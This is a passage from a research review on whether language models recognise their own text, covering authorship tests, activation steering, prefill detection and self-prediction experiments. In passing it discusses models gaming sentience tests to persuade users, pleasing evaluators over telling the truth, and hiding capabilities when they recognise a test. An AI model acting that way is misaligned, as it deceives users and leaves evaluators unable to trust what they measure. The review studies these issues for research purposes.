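| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

A year earlier, the models in Bai's study had done no better than guessing. The tasks differ, but that alone cannot explain how much higher the top scores in the table are. Bai and colleagues' conclusion that models face a basic barrier to self-recognition now looks premature, at least as an explanation of why models could not sort texts by company.

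The new results are not evidence of self-recognition, however, because Desai and colleagues asked "who wrote this?" and never "did you write this?" Opus 5.5 scored 97.8 per cent overall, which required it to do nearly as well on GPT and Gemini texts as on Claude's. It appears to know three styles, including its own. In its explanations, it mentions that Claude puts spaces round its dashes and ends stories quietly, and that GPT hedges and often uses aphorisms. If someone asked it whether it had written a text, it could notice that the text sounded like Claude, recall that it is Claude, and say yes, using the same kind of familiarity that lets a person recognise a sister's handwriting.

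This method also produces predictable false alarms. The three best models attributed at least 89 per cent of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. Desai and colleagues think this may be because the Chinese models' developers trained them on Claude's output.

Exact versions were much harder to identify. Opus 5.5 named the right version for about half the texts by three models released before the middle of 2025, and for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. A model learns what other models sound like from its training data, and the data used to train a new model can contain little of that model's own writing. So Opus 5.5 passes if "its own" text means any text by a Claude model, and probably fails if it means text by Opus 5.5.

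The studies disagree partly over what counts as recognising one's own text. *AwarenessBench* counts any success at telling a model's own text from a human's, whereas Davidson and Bai required models to tell themselves from other models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes own-text recognition as contested and contrasts the positive results of Panickssery, Ackerman and their colleagues with Bai's. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a study by Laine and colleagues in which some models performed clearly above chance and others did not.

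A model's apparent ability to recognise its own text can depend heavily on the other texts in the test. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written various one-sentence summaries. It claimed 85 to 88 per cent of its own and almost none of the human ones. On a test with only those two kinds of summary, its balanced accuracy would be about 93 per cent. But it claimed a base model's summaries about as often as its own, so if those replaced the human ones, its balanced accuracy would be about 50 per cent.

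G. also had the same model write summaries in character. The chat model claimed as its own 89 per cent of those it had written as a librarian and 5 per cent of those it had written as a pirate. It was wrong to disown the pirate's summaries if its self is the network of numbers that produced the text, but right if its self is the assistant character that developers trained it to play. G. favours the second reading and calls the ability "Assistant-recognition". On either reading, the model is judging whether the text sounds like the assistant. G. relates this to how predictable the text is to the model. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that chat models, unlike base models, predict more confidently when reading their own text than when reading other models' text.

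### Changing the text, as an experimenter marks a face

In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce Gallup's mark test by altering part of a story that a model had written and asking the model to find the altered part. They used 36,000 stories and six leading models of the time, and had a model make the alterations. The models consistently beat chance, but their accuracy depended on which model had written the story and which had altered it. They did worse on longer stories, and worst when the change was near the beginning or the end.

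This is closer to the mark test because the model has to find something out of place in its own work. But a reader can also notice an out-of-place passage in someone else's work. Testing for self-recognition would require showing the altered story to a different model as well and seeing whether the original writer did better. An alteration by the model that wrote the story could serve as a kind of sham mark, since the text changes but the style should not.

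The researchers also told the models what to look for. A more natural test would insert unusual words into the model's side of a conversation and check whether it objects without being asked. *a mirror test for llms*, an online account of an experiment on recent models, argues that this would not work either. A model that objects may only be detecting a departure from its usual conversational style, or its developers may have trained it to notice prefill, which is text that someone else has placed in its reply as if the model had written it.

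Screenshots come closer to a live mirror. In *ChatGPT can learn indirect control*, a user told ChatGPT that every message would contain an image made according to a secret rule, and that it had to make the names of the seven days of the week appear in the image. Each image was a screenshot of the conversation, so ChatGPT only had to write the names in its reply for them to appear in the next one. It succeeded in three games out of four.

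As with a mirror, what the model saw depended on what it did. But its success depended mostly on the label "ChatGPT", which the screenshots showed beside its replies. Commenters found that it often failed when they cropped the label out, and when the user sent screenshots of a different conversation, ChatGPT took them for its own.

Other people who tried the game without the label had mixed results. In one attempt, ChatGPT won by accident, because it listed the days of the week while explaining how to edit an image. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded at once with the names cropped out. But the whole conversation was still in the model's input, so it could compare the words in the image with its previous reply, which a simple program can also do. A good control would be a screenshot that contained the model's exact words but came from a conversation in which someone else had written them.

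The Mirror-Window Game, from *a mirror test for llms*, removes these clues. On each turn the model writes one word, and then sees two words labelled "Source 1" and "Source 2". One is its own and the other comes from a list or another model. Its input doesn't record which word it wrote. It has up to 20 turns to work out which source it is, and can guess only once.

The game allows something like contingency testing. A model could write an odd word, or spread a message such as "I'm the mirror" over several turns, so that on later turns it would know which source was trying to identify itself.

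Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, won nearly every game against fixed lists of words that other models had chosen. It still did well when the list came from its own answers to a neutral request for words. It wrote words such as "Kaleidoscope" and "Luminescence", saw that the other source tended to use "Cascade" and "Harmony", and reasoned that the more elaborate words sounded like its own, rather than using either trick.

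The experimenters then made the other source harder to distinguish from Opus. When it copied Opus's words exactly for the first one to three turns and then continued in the same style, Opus did no better than chance. Opus could still have won by sending itself a message after the copying stopped, since the other source had not been told about the game. Opus also did no better than chance when the experimenters told it that the other source was a copy of itself, even though that source was a model only continuing the pattern of words.

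## Signals inside language models reading their own text

In the Mirror-Window Game, Opus 4.6 seemed to identify itself by its word preferences, and it lost that advantage when the other source had similar preferences. Researchers who see only a model's answers have to guess which cues it used, but they can test the guess if they can also record and alter its activations while it reads.

A model that correctly identifies a text as its own may be relying on the style, on how predictable it finds the words, or on some trace of having produced them. A trace would be better evidence of self-recognition, because any reader who knows that kind of writing well can use style or predictability. Such a trace could survive only in the wording itself or, within one conversation, in the activations that the model computed earlier.

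### Claiming whatever is unsurprising

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. The model gives each word a probability before seeing it, and perplexity combines these probabilities:

surprise of a word = −ln(probability the model gave it)

perplexity = e^(average surprise)

If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their perplexity would be 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

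A language model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text should have low perplexity for it. It could pass many tests by labelling any low-perplexity text as its own. That would not be self-recognition, because the model would also attribute to itself a nursery rhyme that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

G. found evidence against the simplest version of this rule. Llama 3.1 70B predicted famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence with high confidence, yet almost never labelled them as its own. But the model was also good at naming famous human authors from short extracts, so it may have rejected the Declaration because it recognised the source. An obscure text that the model had memorised would be a fairer test.

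### Making a model claim a text

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, compared the chat and base versions of a small Meta model. When shown pairs of texts, the chat model picked its own over a person's in all four collections. It relied partly on length, since its own texts were usually longer. When the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, it could still tell its own from human ones but largely lost the ability to tell them from those of other chat models.

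With single texts, the researchers counted how often the model gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a person's. This avoids using a fixed cut-off, which can make a model that rarely answers "yes" seem unable to recognise its own text. The chat model scored 57, 61, 52 and 66 per cent on the four collections, and only the 52 was within the range expected by chance. The base model scored between 48 and 50 per cent on all four.

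Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, does not explain these results. In the collection where the model had continued someone else's passage, its own continuation had lower perplexity under the model than the human original in 99 per cent of pairs. The model could have identified its own text almost perfectly by choosing the one with lower perplexity, but its choices were unrelated to the difference in perplexity.

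Before the researchers equalised the lengths of the texts, the base model detected the difference in length but attributed the longer texts to someone else, when they were its own. It could distinguish the two styles but not identify which was its own. The chat model apparently learned to identify its own style during its further training as an assistant.

To find out how the chat model decides whether it wrote a text, Ackerman and Panickssery took 290 pairs of texts that it had labelled correctly and recorded its activations just before it answered. They averaged the difference between its activations for its own texts and for human texts to get a direction, a list of numbers that can be added to a model's activations or removed from them. They also subtracted whatever the direction shared with simple answers such as "A", "yes" or "I".

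Adding this direction about halfway through the network could make the model say it had written every text, and subtracting it could make the model deny writing any of them. Without the direction, the model attributed a news report about election lawsuits to a journalist, but with it, the model answered "I think that I wrote this!" With the direction added, it also chose "I am" when asked whether it or someone else was Optimus Prime, a robot made by Tesla.

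The direction therefore controls whether the model claims a text as its own, but the model may not need it to recognise its own writing. When the researchers removed the direction, the share of texts the model claimed fell from about half to under 30 per cent, whether or not it had written them, much as if it were using a stricter cut-off. Removing the direction only from the activations for the text under judgement had a small effect, lowering the model's confidence in the right answer in 56 to 58 per cent of single-text trials, where 50 per cent would mean no effect.

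The texts that most activated the direction were warm and encouraging, including one about donating socks. Those at the other extreme were angry forum posts or technical prose. The simplest explanation is that the chat model has learned that it is a friendly assistant, and identifies texts that sound like one as its own. This involves some knowledge of its own style, which the base model lacked. But many chat models write in that style, and the model could barely tell its own texts from theirs.

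### Signatures in the activations

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, report much higher scores without asking the models anything. Four small models wrote one- or two-sentence summaries of 8,192 BBC articles. The researchers fed these and the human summaries back into each model, averaged its activations over each text, and trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups. For comparison, they sorted the summaries by perplexity alone.

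The table shows the percentage chance that each method ranks a random summary by the model above a random human one, where guessing would score 50.

| Model | Activations, with article | Perplexity, with article | Activations, without article | Perplexity, without article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 100 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100.0 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 47.5 |
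| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.8 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 52.3 |

Perplexity distinguishes a model's own summaries from human ones almost perfectly when the model can see the article, probably because its own summary is the text it would predict next. Without the article, perplexity is useless, and for Ministral it is misleading, because the human summaries had lower perplexity than the model's own. The researchers suspect that Ministral had seen some of the same material in training.

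The classifier must therefore use something other than perplexity. Simple formatting does not explain its success either. When the researchers removed capitals and punctuation and kept only pairs of similar length, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

However, the classifier seems to detect machine writing more than the model's own writing. Ardoin and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and the summaries that model wrote, then tested it on summaries by other models. It was right 98.0 per cent of the time on Llama's own summaries and 98.7 per cent on Ministral's. The classifiers for the two smaller Llama models also did slightly better on Ministral's text than on their own model's.

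The classifier for Ministral is the exception. It was right 99.9 per cent of the time on its own model's summaries and 77 to 81 per cent on the Llama models'. Ardoin and colleagues see this as a sign that the traces are partly specific to each model. The difference might also reflect length, because Ministral's summaries averaged 44 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 31 for Llama 3.1 8B's and 26 for those written by people.

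Even a classifier that picked out only one model's text would not show that the model recognises the text as its own. The researchers supplied the labels that connect a pattern in the activations with the word "own", as Zhou and colleagues did in their experiment.

In the second half of the study, the researchers deliberately left a trace in a model's text. As the model wrote, they added a random direction to its activations, with 99.7 per cent of the direction's numbers set to zero. They then gave the finished text to an ordinary copy of the model and examined its activations. A trained classifier could tell which of two random directions had been used in 99 per cent of texts, and in 89 per cent after another program had paraphrased them. Simply checking which direction the activations were closer to gave the right answer for 85 per cent of the original texts.

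This signature resembles an experimenter's mark, since the researchers found no obvious sign of it in the wording. But the ordinary copy did not report the mark, and there is no evidence that only a copy of the same model could reveal it. When Ministral wrote the steered texts and Llama read them, the classifier did little better than chance, which is unsurprising because the same list of numbers represents something different inside another network. A better test would be to train a classifier on Ministral's activations as it read Llama's text. If that classifier also found the signature, any capable reader could find the trace in the wording.

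### Judging a text in character

Both studies compare a model's text with text by someone else. G. had Llama 3.1 70B write summaries as each of 22 characters, then judge them as the ordinary Assistant and as each character. On average, a character claimed to have written 78 per cent of its own summaries. Claims between characters were often one-sided. As a pirate, the model claimed 97 per cent of the dragon's summaries, but as a dragon it claimed only 30 per cent of the pirate's.

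G. explains this with entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word before it sees it. Entropy is near zero when the model is almost sure, and 0.69 when it considers two words equally likely. For characters very unlike the Assistant, the best predictor of a claim was how much less uncertain the character was than the Assistant about the same text:

advantage = Assistant's entropy − character's entropy

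Suppose, for illustration, that the Assistant has an entropy of 1.5 on a summary full of sea slang and the pirate has 0.9. The pirate's advantage is 0.6, so it will probably claim the summary as its own. If the Assistant has 0.4 on a plain summary and the pirate has 0.7, the pirate's advantage is −0.3 and it will probably disown the summary.

G. tried 22 other characters in place of the Assistant as the point of comparison. For seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the Assistant was among the three best of the 23. G. suggests that the model in effect compares the text's probability under its current character with its probability under its default one. The evidence is mostly correlational and comes from one model, and a rule based on this comparison predicted the claims of characters left out of the fitting only moderately well (a correlation of 0.47).

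On this account, the model recognises which of its voices a text suits, and not whether its own network produced it.

### Reading its own reply

These tests use texts from earlier exchanges. A reply in progress is closer to a live reflection, because the model reads each word back as it writes. G. and Lindsey found that chat models were more confident when reading their own text, even when all the models had written as pirates or as scientists. The effect was absent in the smallest models they tried and grew with model size.

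Part of the explanation is a feedback loop. After an unsurprising word, a model tends to become more certain about the next one (its entropy falls), and its own words rarely surprise it. G. and Lindsey supported this by altering activations that represent surprise. Entropy rose when they pushed these activations towards high surprise and fell when they pushed them towards low surprise. Something else also contributes, because in a chat format entropy fell even after words that were exactly as surprising as the model expected.

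The effect is also connected to the assistant's role. The developers of OLMo 3 32B published versions from several stages of its training. After the first stage beyond the base model, OLMo was more certain about its own text than about other models' only when the text appeared as the assistant's reply. When the text appeared as a user's words, OLMo was less certain about its own. After later stages, it was more certain about its own text in all formats.

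Prefilling the start of a chat model's reply can reduce this certainty. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, a chat model tends to choose the same few foods, while a base model's choices vary more. The researchers started the reply with "Haggis is", words the model had used when asked directly about haggis. Llama 3.1 70B was less certain about the rest of its reply than when the same words followed the direct question. The base model was more certain.

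The words were the same in both cases, so style cannot explain the difference. The chat model was reacting to words it was unlikely to write at that point. This reaction to surprise did not require the model to represent the words as someone else's.

### Reporting that someone else wrote the opening

G. and Lindsey also asked Llama to finish its answer and then judge whether researchers had written the beginning. To see how it decided, they changed the numbers that the network stores for earlier words and uses as it writes. They replaced the numbers for the open question about a food with those for the direct question about haggis. This could change the verdict even when they did it after the reply was complete.

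In the five subject areas where the model reliably noticed a prefill, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. After the replacement, the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. When the model had freely chosen another food, giving it the stored numbers for the haggis question could also make it falsely report a prefill.

This judgement seems to use a different signal from the change in certainty. When the researchers restored only the part of the alteration that represents surprise and entropy, the judgement did not change, but restoring the remaining part reproduced the whole effect. G. and Lindsey suggest that this separation could explain why some studies link models' preference for their own text to perplexity, while Ackerman and Panickssery found that perplexity hardly affects what a model says about authorship.

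G.'s study of characters complicates that explanation. Pushing activations towards low entropy just before a human-written summary raised the rate at which the model claimed to have written it from 16 to 71 per cent. Judging a separate text and detecting a prefill may therefore rely on different signals, although the model reports its judgement explicitly in both tasks.

G. and Lindsey think the model stores an intention while reading the question and later compares its reply with it. The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the replacement changes what the model registers as the question, so that a reply about haggis now answers it and a reply about pizza does not. Any reader could notice that mismatch, whoever wrote the reply.

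### Planting an earlier thought

In the prefill experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey showed Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually said it was an accident.

In other trials, he added a representation of bread to Claude's activations from when it read the sentence. He computed this representation by taking the activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for similar requests about other words. After this change, Claude more often said it had intended the word, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread.

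Lindsey ran 50 combinations of sentence and word. He did not count a reply as a denial if the model first accepted the word and then had doubts. Planting an unrelated concept did not reduce denials as much as planting the matching concept, and planting the matching concept after the forced reply did not have a similar effect. He also tested whether the model could still copy the sentence accurately, to make sure the planted concept had not overwritten what it read. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested.

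Style is unlikely to explain the result, because the forced reply was a single word that stayed the same when Claude's verdict changed. The verdict depended on something that a reader of the conversation could not see. The result is therefore better evidence that Claude has access to its own earlier states than any test that asks a model to judge a finished text.

The simplest mechanism Lindsey proposes is a check of whether the word in the reply matches the activations that came before it. The robot Nico did something similar when it compared its motor commands with the movement it saw. Claude's check uses a private signal to decide whether Claude produced a word, but it doesn't require a general concept of self. The check can be wrong, as it was each time Claude accepted a word that Lindsey had inserted.

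Claude's check of whether it meant to say "bread" might not be specific to its own words. The planted concept could have made the word seem a natural response to the sentence, whoever was responding. Lindsey leaves open whether models attach such internal states to the assistant in particular. Researchers could test this by having another character in the conversation say "bread", planting the same concept beforehand, and asking Claude whether that character meant it. If the planted concept made Claude equally willing to accept the word as intended, Claude would be judging which words fit the context rather than which ones it had planned to say.

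## How to build a test that is hard to pass without self-awareness

When Claude changed its verdict about the word "bread", and when Happy the elephant touched her white cross, each did what a self-aware subject would do, but a subject without self-awareness might have done the same. How much either result should change anyone's mind depends on how probable it would be with and without self-awareness.

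### What a pass is worth

A pass supports self-awareness only as far as a self-aware subject is likelier to pass than one that is not. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of a pass with self-awareness ÷ probability of a pass without it

odds of self-awareness after a pass = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a self-aware animal would pass a certain mark test 70 per cent of the time, and that an animal without self-awareness would pass 50 per cent of the time because it can feel the mark. A pass is then 1.4 times as likely from a self-aware animal (0.7 ÷ 0.5). Someone who first gave the animal a 20 per cent chance of being self-aware (odds of one to four) should raise that only to 26 per cent after a pass. If the experimenters switch to a mark that the animal cannot feel, and the pass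 rate without self-awareness drops to 5 per cent, a pass becomes 14 times as likely from a self-aware animal and raises the chance from 20 to 78 per cent.

The better mark also makes a failure more informative, because nearly every animal without self-awareness now fails. But a control can weaken the test too. If the new procedure frightened the animals and halved the pass rate among self-aware ones, the ratio of their pass rate to that of animals without self-awareness would fall from 14 to 7.

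Nobody knows these probabilities for a real species, and the hardest to estimate is the chance of a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Suppose one in five animals without self-awareness had such a shortcut and passed half the time by using it. The pass rate for animals without self-awareness would rise from 5 to 14 per cent, and the ratio would fall from 14 to 5. A different test on which the shortcut is useless would help more than repeating the first, since an animal that passed by a shortcut can use it again.

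A likelihood ratio also applies to one claim at a time. If Morin is right that passing takes only kinaesthetic-visual matching, animals that can do this pass equally often with or without private self-awareness. The ratio for private self-awareness would then be close to 1 however good the controls were, although the ratio for mirror self-recognition might be high.

### Machines that have learned from people

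An animal can pass a test without self-awareness mainly through touch, habit, luck or training. A language model has also learned from an enormous amount of writing by self-aware people. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, philosophers who work on animal minds, call the resulting difficulty the gaming problem. In an essay in the magazine *Aeon*, quoted by York University's news site YFile (2023), they say a system games a test when it has no feelings but uses human-written training data to mimic behaviour that would persuade people it has them. The system need not intend to deceive anyone. In another passage, quoted by LSE (2023), they point out that persuading users of its sentience could serve many objectives a non-sentient system might have. For example, an app's developers might reward it for keeping people talking.

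Birch explains the contrast with animals in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*. A researcher watching a mouse need not worry that it knows what humans find persuasive, but a language model's training data very likely contained all it needs to learn this.

Andrews and Birch write about sentience, the capacity to feel, but their argument applies equally to self-awareness. Training text raises one term of the likelihood ratio, the probability that a model passes without self-awareness. Rewards did the same for Skinner's pigeons, but an experimenter can test an untrained pigeon, whereas nobody has a capable language model that has learned nothing from people.

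### Keeping the answers from the machine

One remedy is to withhold the human material. In 2017 the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed the AI Consciousness Test, or ACT. They observe that nearly every adult easily understands stories about ghosts, life after death or minds swapping bodies. In Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?* they argue that something that had never had an experience would find these ideas exceedingly hard to grasp, much as someone deaf from birth would find it hard to appreciate a Bach concerto.

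In Schneider and Turner's test for machine consciousness, an examiner asks questions that become harder in stages. The examiner first asks whether the machine thinks of itself as anything other than its physical self, then discusses scenarios such as body-swapping, then moves on to philosophical questions about consciousness. At the hardest stage, the examiner waits to see whether the machine comes up with such ideas on its own. To prevent it from gaming the test, its developers keep it in a "box", without access to the internet or to information about consciousness or neuroscience. Schneider and Turner regard passing as sufficient evidence of consciousness but not as necessary for it, since infants and animals would fail.

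The ACT tests for consciousness, and an animal could recognise itself in a mirror without thinking about souls. But the ACT's opening question is about the machine's idea of itself, and its box, which limits what the machine can learn beforehand, would suit a mirror test just as well. *MIRROR on the Wall*, for instance, could not exclude the possibility that its models relied on what they had learned about mirrors in training.

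The online essay *The Functionalist Case for Machine Consciousness* points out that developers did not keep current language models in such a box, so a good conversation about ghosts with one of them proves little. Removing the words "consciousness" and "soul" from the training text would not be enough, because novels, diaries and film reviews describe people's inner lives without using those words. Schneider does not treat fluent talk from a chatbot as a pass. In *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, she holds that models like ChatGPT are not conscious, but that some other existing systems are serious candidates.

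In *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (2020), the philosophers David Billy Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel raise two objections. The practical one is that the machine must know enough to understand the questions but not enough to fake the answers, a level of knowledge they call an "epistemic sweet spot". For example, to answer Schneider's sample question "Could you survive the permanent deletion of your program?", the machine needs the idea of survival and words for whatever reaction a conscious being might have. A machine with the right level of knowledge could talk sensibly about a film in which two people swap jobs, but would struggle with one in which they swap bodies unless it was conscious. Udell and Schwitzgebel assume for the sake of argument that developers could find this level.

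Their main objection is what they call the audience problem. People who want such a test worry that a machine might behave as if it were conscious without having the right internal structure. They would still have that worry after the machine passed, because there may be a complete explanation of its answers that involves no consciousness. In an extreme case, the machine might look up every reply in one gigantic table. Neuroscientists could also explain a human's answers by describing her brain, but the processes they described would presumably be the ones that make her conscious, whereas the processes that explain the machine's answers might not make it conscious. Meanwhile, people who readily accept that a sophisticated machine is conscious do not need the test. Bishop (2018), in *Is Anyone Home?*, a commentary on the ACT, is an example of a sceptic, since he doubts in general that computation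 produces consciousness.

The audience problem is a disagreement about the likelihood ratio. A sceptic who gives a machine a 1 per cent chance of being conscious, and accepts a ratio of 14 for the test, should raise the chance to 12 per cent after a pass. If the sceptic thinks an unconscious machine would pass just as easily, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should not change. Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that most sceptics should take the second view. They still think the ACT could be useful to theorists with suitable views, perhaps combined with other tests. The test would be more persuasive if the ratio were based on measuring how often systems that everyone agrees are unconscious pass it, instead of on a guess.

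### Whether a model can predict itself better than an outsider can

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found a way to make such a measurement for one kind of self-knowledge. They did not try to keep a model ignorant. They gave another model the same information about it and compared the two, in four steps:

1. Give a model many short prompts and record its answers.
2. Train that model further on questions about its own answers, such as what the second letter of its response would be.
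3. Train a different model on the same questions and answers about the first model.
4. Ask both models about the first model's answers to new kinds of prompt.

If two models predict the first model's answers using only what they learned in training, the first should have no consistent advantage. The questions ask about a property of the answer because a model could respond to "What would you say?" by just answering the prompt. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should reply "u" when asked for the second letter of its answer. The models had to reply without first reasoning in writing.

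Llama 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6 per cent of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general ability cannot explain the gap. Extra training data did not close it, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent.

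Binder and colleagues then took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behaviour and trained it further on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how the model behaved, but the new training data included no questions about its behaviour. The model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time, so it had not just memorised facts about itself.

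The researchers suggest that the model uses self-simulation: it works out internally what it would answer, then reads off the letter. This would give it information that no outsider has, but it does not require the model to think about itself. A person asked which animal they would name first can let a name come to mind without reflecting on who they are. A further control would be to ask the self-trained Llama what GPT-4o would answer. If it gave its own answers again, it would be using its own network without distinguishing itself from anyone else.

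The advantage was also narrow. Models could not beat simple guessing on questions about longer replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. This fits the self-simulation explanation, because a model cannot compose a whole story before its first word. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer under pressure from a user 74.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted this about Llama correctly 76.5 per cent of the time. Training in self-prediction did not consistently improve the models on other tests of self-knowledge.

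Later researchers have often found no advantage. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection as a process that gives a system information about its internal states more reliably than any equally easy method available to an outsider. Someone who learns that they had a fever in their sleep by reading the thermometer afterwards has not introspected, because anyone could have read it. The researchers tested four OpenAI and Google models on their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a program picks each word from the probabilities the model computes. Each model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. They were no better at judging their own sentences than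 at judging those of other models.

Temperature is a hard case for introspection because the program applies it after the network has computed the probabilities. The network can detect its effects only in the output text, which any reader can also see. Grammar is a fairer test because the network does compute how probable a sentence is. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' stated judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. It calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

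*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an experiment similar to Binder's, in which Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned to judge claims about their own behaviour and about the other's. Each model judged claims about the other as well as the other judged claims about itself. These models are much smaller than Llama 70B, and the weakest model in the 2024 study, GPT-3.5, had an advantage of only 0.8 points, so size may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. By contrast, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that training a model to interpret another model's activations usually works better when the interpreter starts as a copy of the model being interpreted.

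### A battery of tests, and a test in text

*The Reasoning Trap* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers give language models a graded "Mirror Test" before and after any training meant to improve reasoning. Binder's comparison would strengthen this proposal. The test measures situational awareness, a model's understanding of what it is and of its circumstances, at five levels, without a mirror or any equivalent. The table gives a probe suggested in the paper for each level, and a way that a model might pass it without the awareness in question.

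| Level | Example of a probe | Another way to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Knows it is an AI | A friend suggests coffee tomorrow, and the model explains that it cannot come | Developers train chat models to describe themselves as AI |
| Recognises its context | The same question comes in a casual setting and an exam-like one, and the model behaves differently | It copies the tone of the request |
| Understands its training | It predicts the behaviour of an imaginary system better when the system's training resembled its own | People have written more about that kind of training |
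| Reasons about consequences for itself | The truth would make it look unhelpful to its evaluators, and it pleases them instead | Training has taught it to please people in general |
| Models itself | It predicts its own behaviour in new situations | It knows how chatbots usually behave |

A second model would rule out the last of these shortcuts, and would also help with the question about training if it had been trained differently. The levels also may not follow a fixed order. Binder's models learned simple self-prediction, which belongs to the top level, but did not consistently improve on other tests of self-knowledge.

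Sahoo and colleagues propose the battery but report no results from it. They worry mainly that a capable model will recognise the test and hide what it knows, which would produce a false negative. Andrews and Birch worry about false positives. Hiding the questions in ordinary conversation, as Sahoo and colleagues recommend, should help with both problems, because a model that does not know it is being tested has less reason to conceal self-awareness or to perform it. But hiding the questions does not remove anything the model has already learned from people.

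In the blog post *Do LLMs pass the mirror test?*, Pascal (2026) tried a hidden test of this kind. He argues that showing a model a line-up of texts just translates a visual test into words, and that Horowitz's experiment with the dogs' altered urine is a better guide. The equivalent for a chat model is to alter its side of a conversation while the user carries on as normal. When he discussed James Bond films with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, he replaced every "g" in its replies with "sg", so that it appeared to have written "sgoldfinsger".

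Gemma ignored this for two turns. In its written reasoning for the third reply, it mentioned "weird typos" in its earlier messages, first calling them its own and then a quirk of "the model". Later it decided to keep the spelling for consistency, and produced it without any editing.

Pascal makes a good case for the medium, but he calls the experiment anecdotal, and it had no control. Anyone reading the conversation would notice the spelling, so Gemma's remark could be ordinary proofreading. If Pascal had garbled his own messages in the same way and Gemma had remarked on them just as readily, the result would not be evidence about its sense of itself. Gemma also adopted the spelling, which suggests that its idea of how it writes came as much from the conversation as from any stable picture of itself.

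### Design rules

The experiments on animals, robots and models suggest several rules, each of which excludes particular shortcuts.

A control condition removes the evidence, such as the mirror, to see whether the subject still succeeds. This excludes touch, guessing and information that has leaked into the task. Dividing the success rate with the evidence by the rate without it also gives a rough likelihood ratio for the claim that the subject used the evidence. In the simulated colour task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right about 1.7 times as often with a mirror as without one. Qwen 3.6 Plus was right less often than Sonnet with the mirror, in 15 of 21 episodes, but it was right in only three without it, a ratio of 5. A success by Qwen is therefore better evidence that the mirror mattered, though some of the difference may come from how readily each model guessed.

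A test can give the subject a false statement about itself that the evidence contradicts. A subject that believes whatever it is told about itself will fail. The statement should come from a source with no special authority, so not from a system prompt. Animals cannot read such a statement, but an experimenter can show them a false image, as the Osaka team did when it showed unmarked wrasse photographs of themselves with a mark added.

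A test can exclude responses produced by training if it measures an ability that nobody rewarded. The new task must differ from the training in more than appearance, as the Shanghai monkeys' self-inspection did. Binder and colleagues tested their models on new kinds of prompts but asked the same kinds of questions, so their result shows only modest transfer.

Delaying or freezing the image shows whether the subject relies on movement or appearance. An animal that recognises itself both in a frozen image and in a live one with an altered appearance cannot depend entirely on either cue. Requiring both excludes a robot that labels as itself whatever starts moving after a motor command, but it can also fail a subject that really recognises itself by movement, so experimenters should use these conditions to tell abilities apart, not as a pass mark.

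Marks that matter to the subject reduce false negatives, but they may trigger a reflex, so the experimenter has to show the same mark on another individual as a control. For a language model, a meaningful mark might be a change that spoils the answer it was producing.

Scoring the process as well as the result excludes lucky successes and explanations made up afterwards. When Ziliotto and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash the wrong colour for itself, it named its true colour at some point in 20 of 21 episodes but chose the right cube in only seven. Gemma4 26B had the mirror in view in every basic episode and was right in 12. Scoring only what the models said, or only where they looked, would have rated both far too highly.

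Finally, experimenters should decide in advance how many subjects to test, how many attempts each gets, which behaviour counts, and what result would count against self-recognition, so that they can't later choose whichever measure favours them. Doing this would have settled how many looks the beluga Natasha needed, and which of a wrasse's movements counted as contingency testing.

### A protocol for an animal

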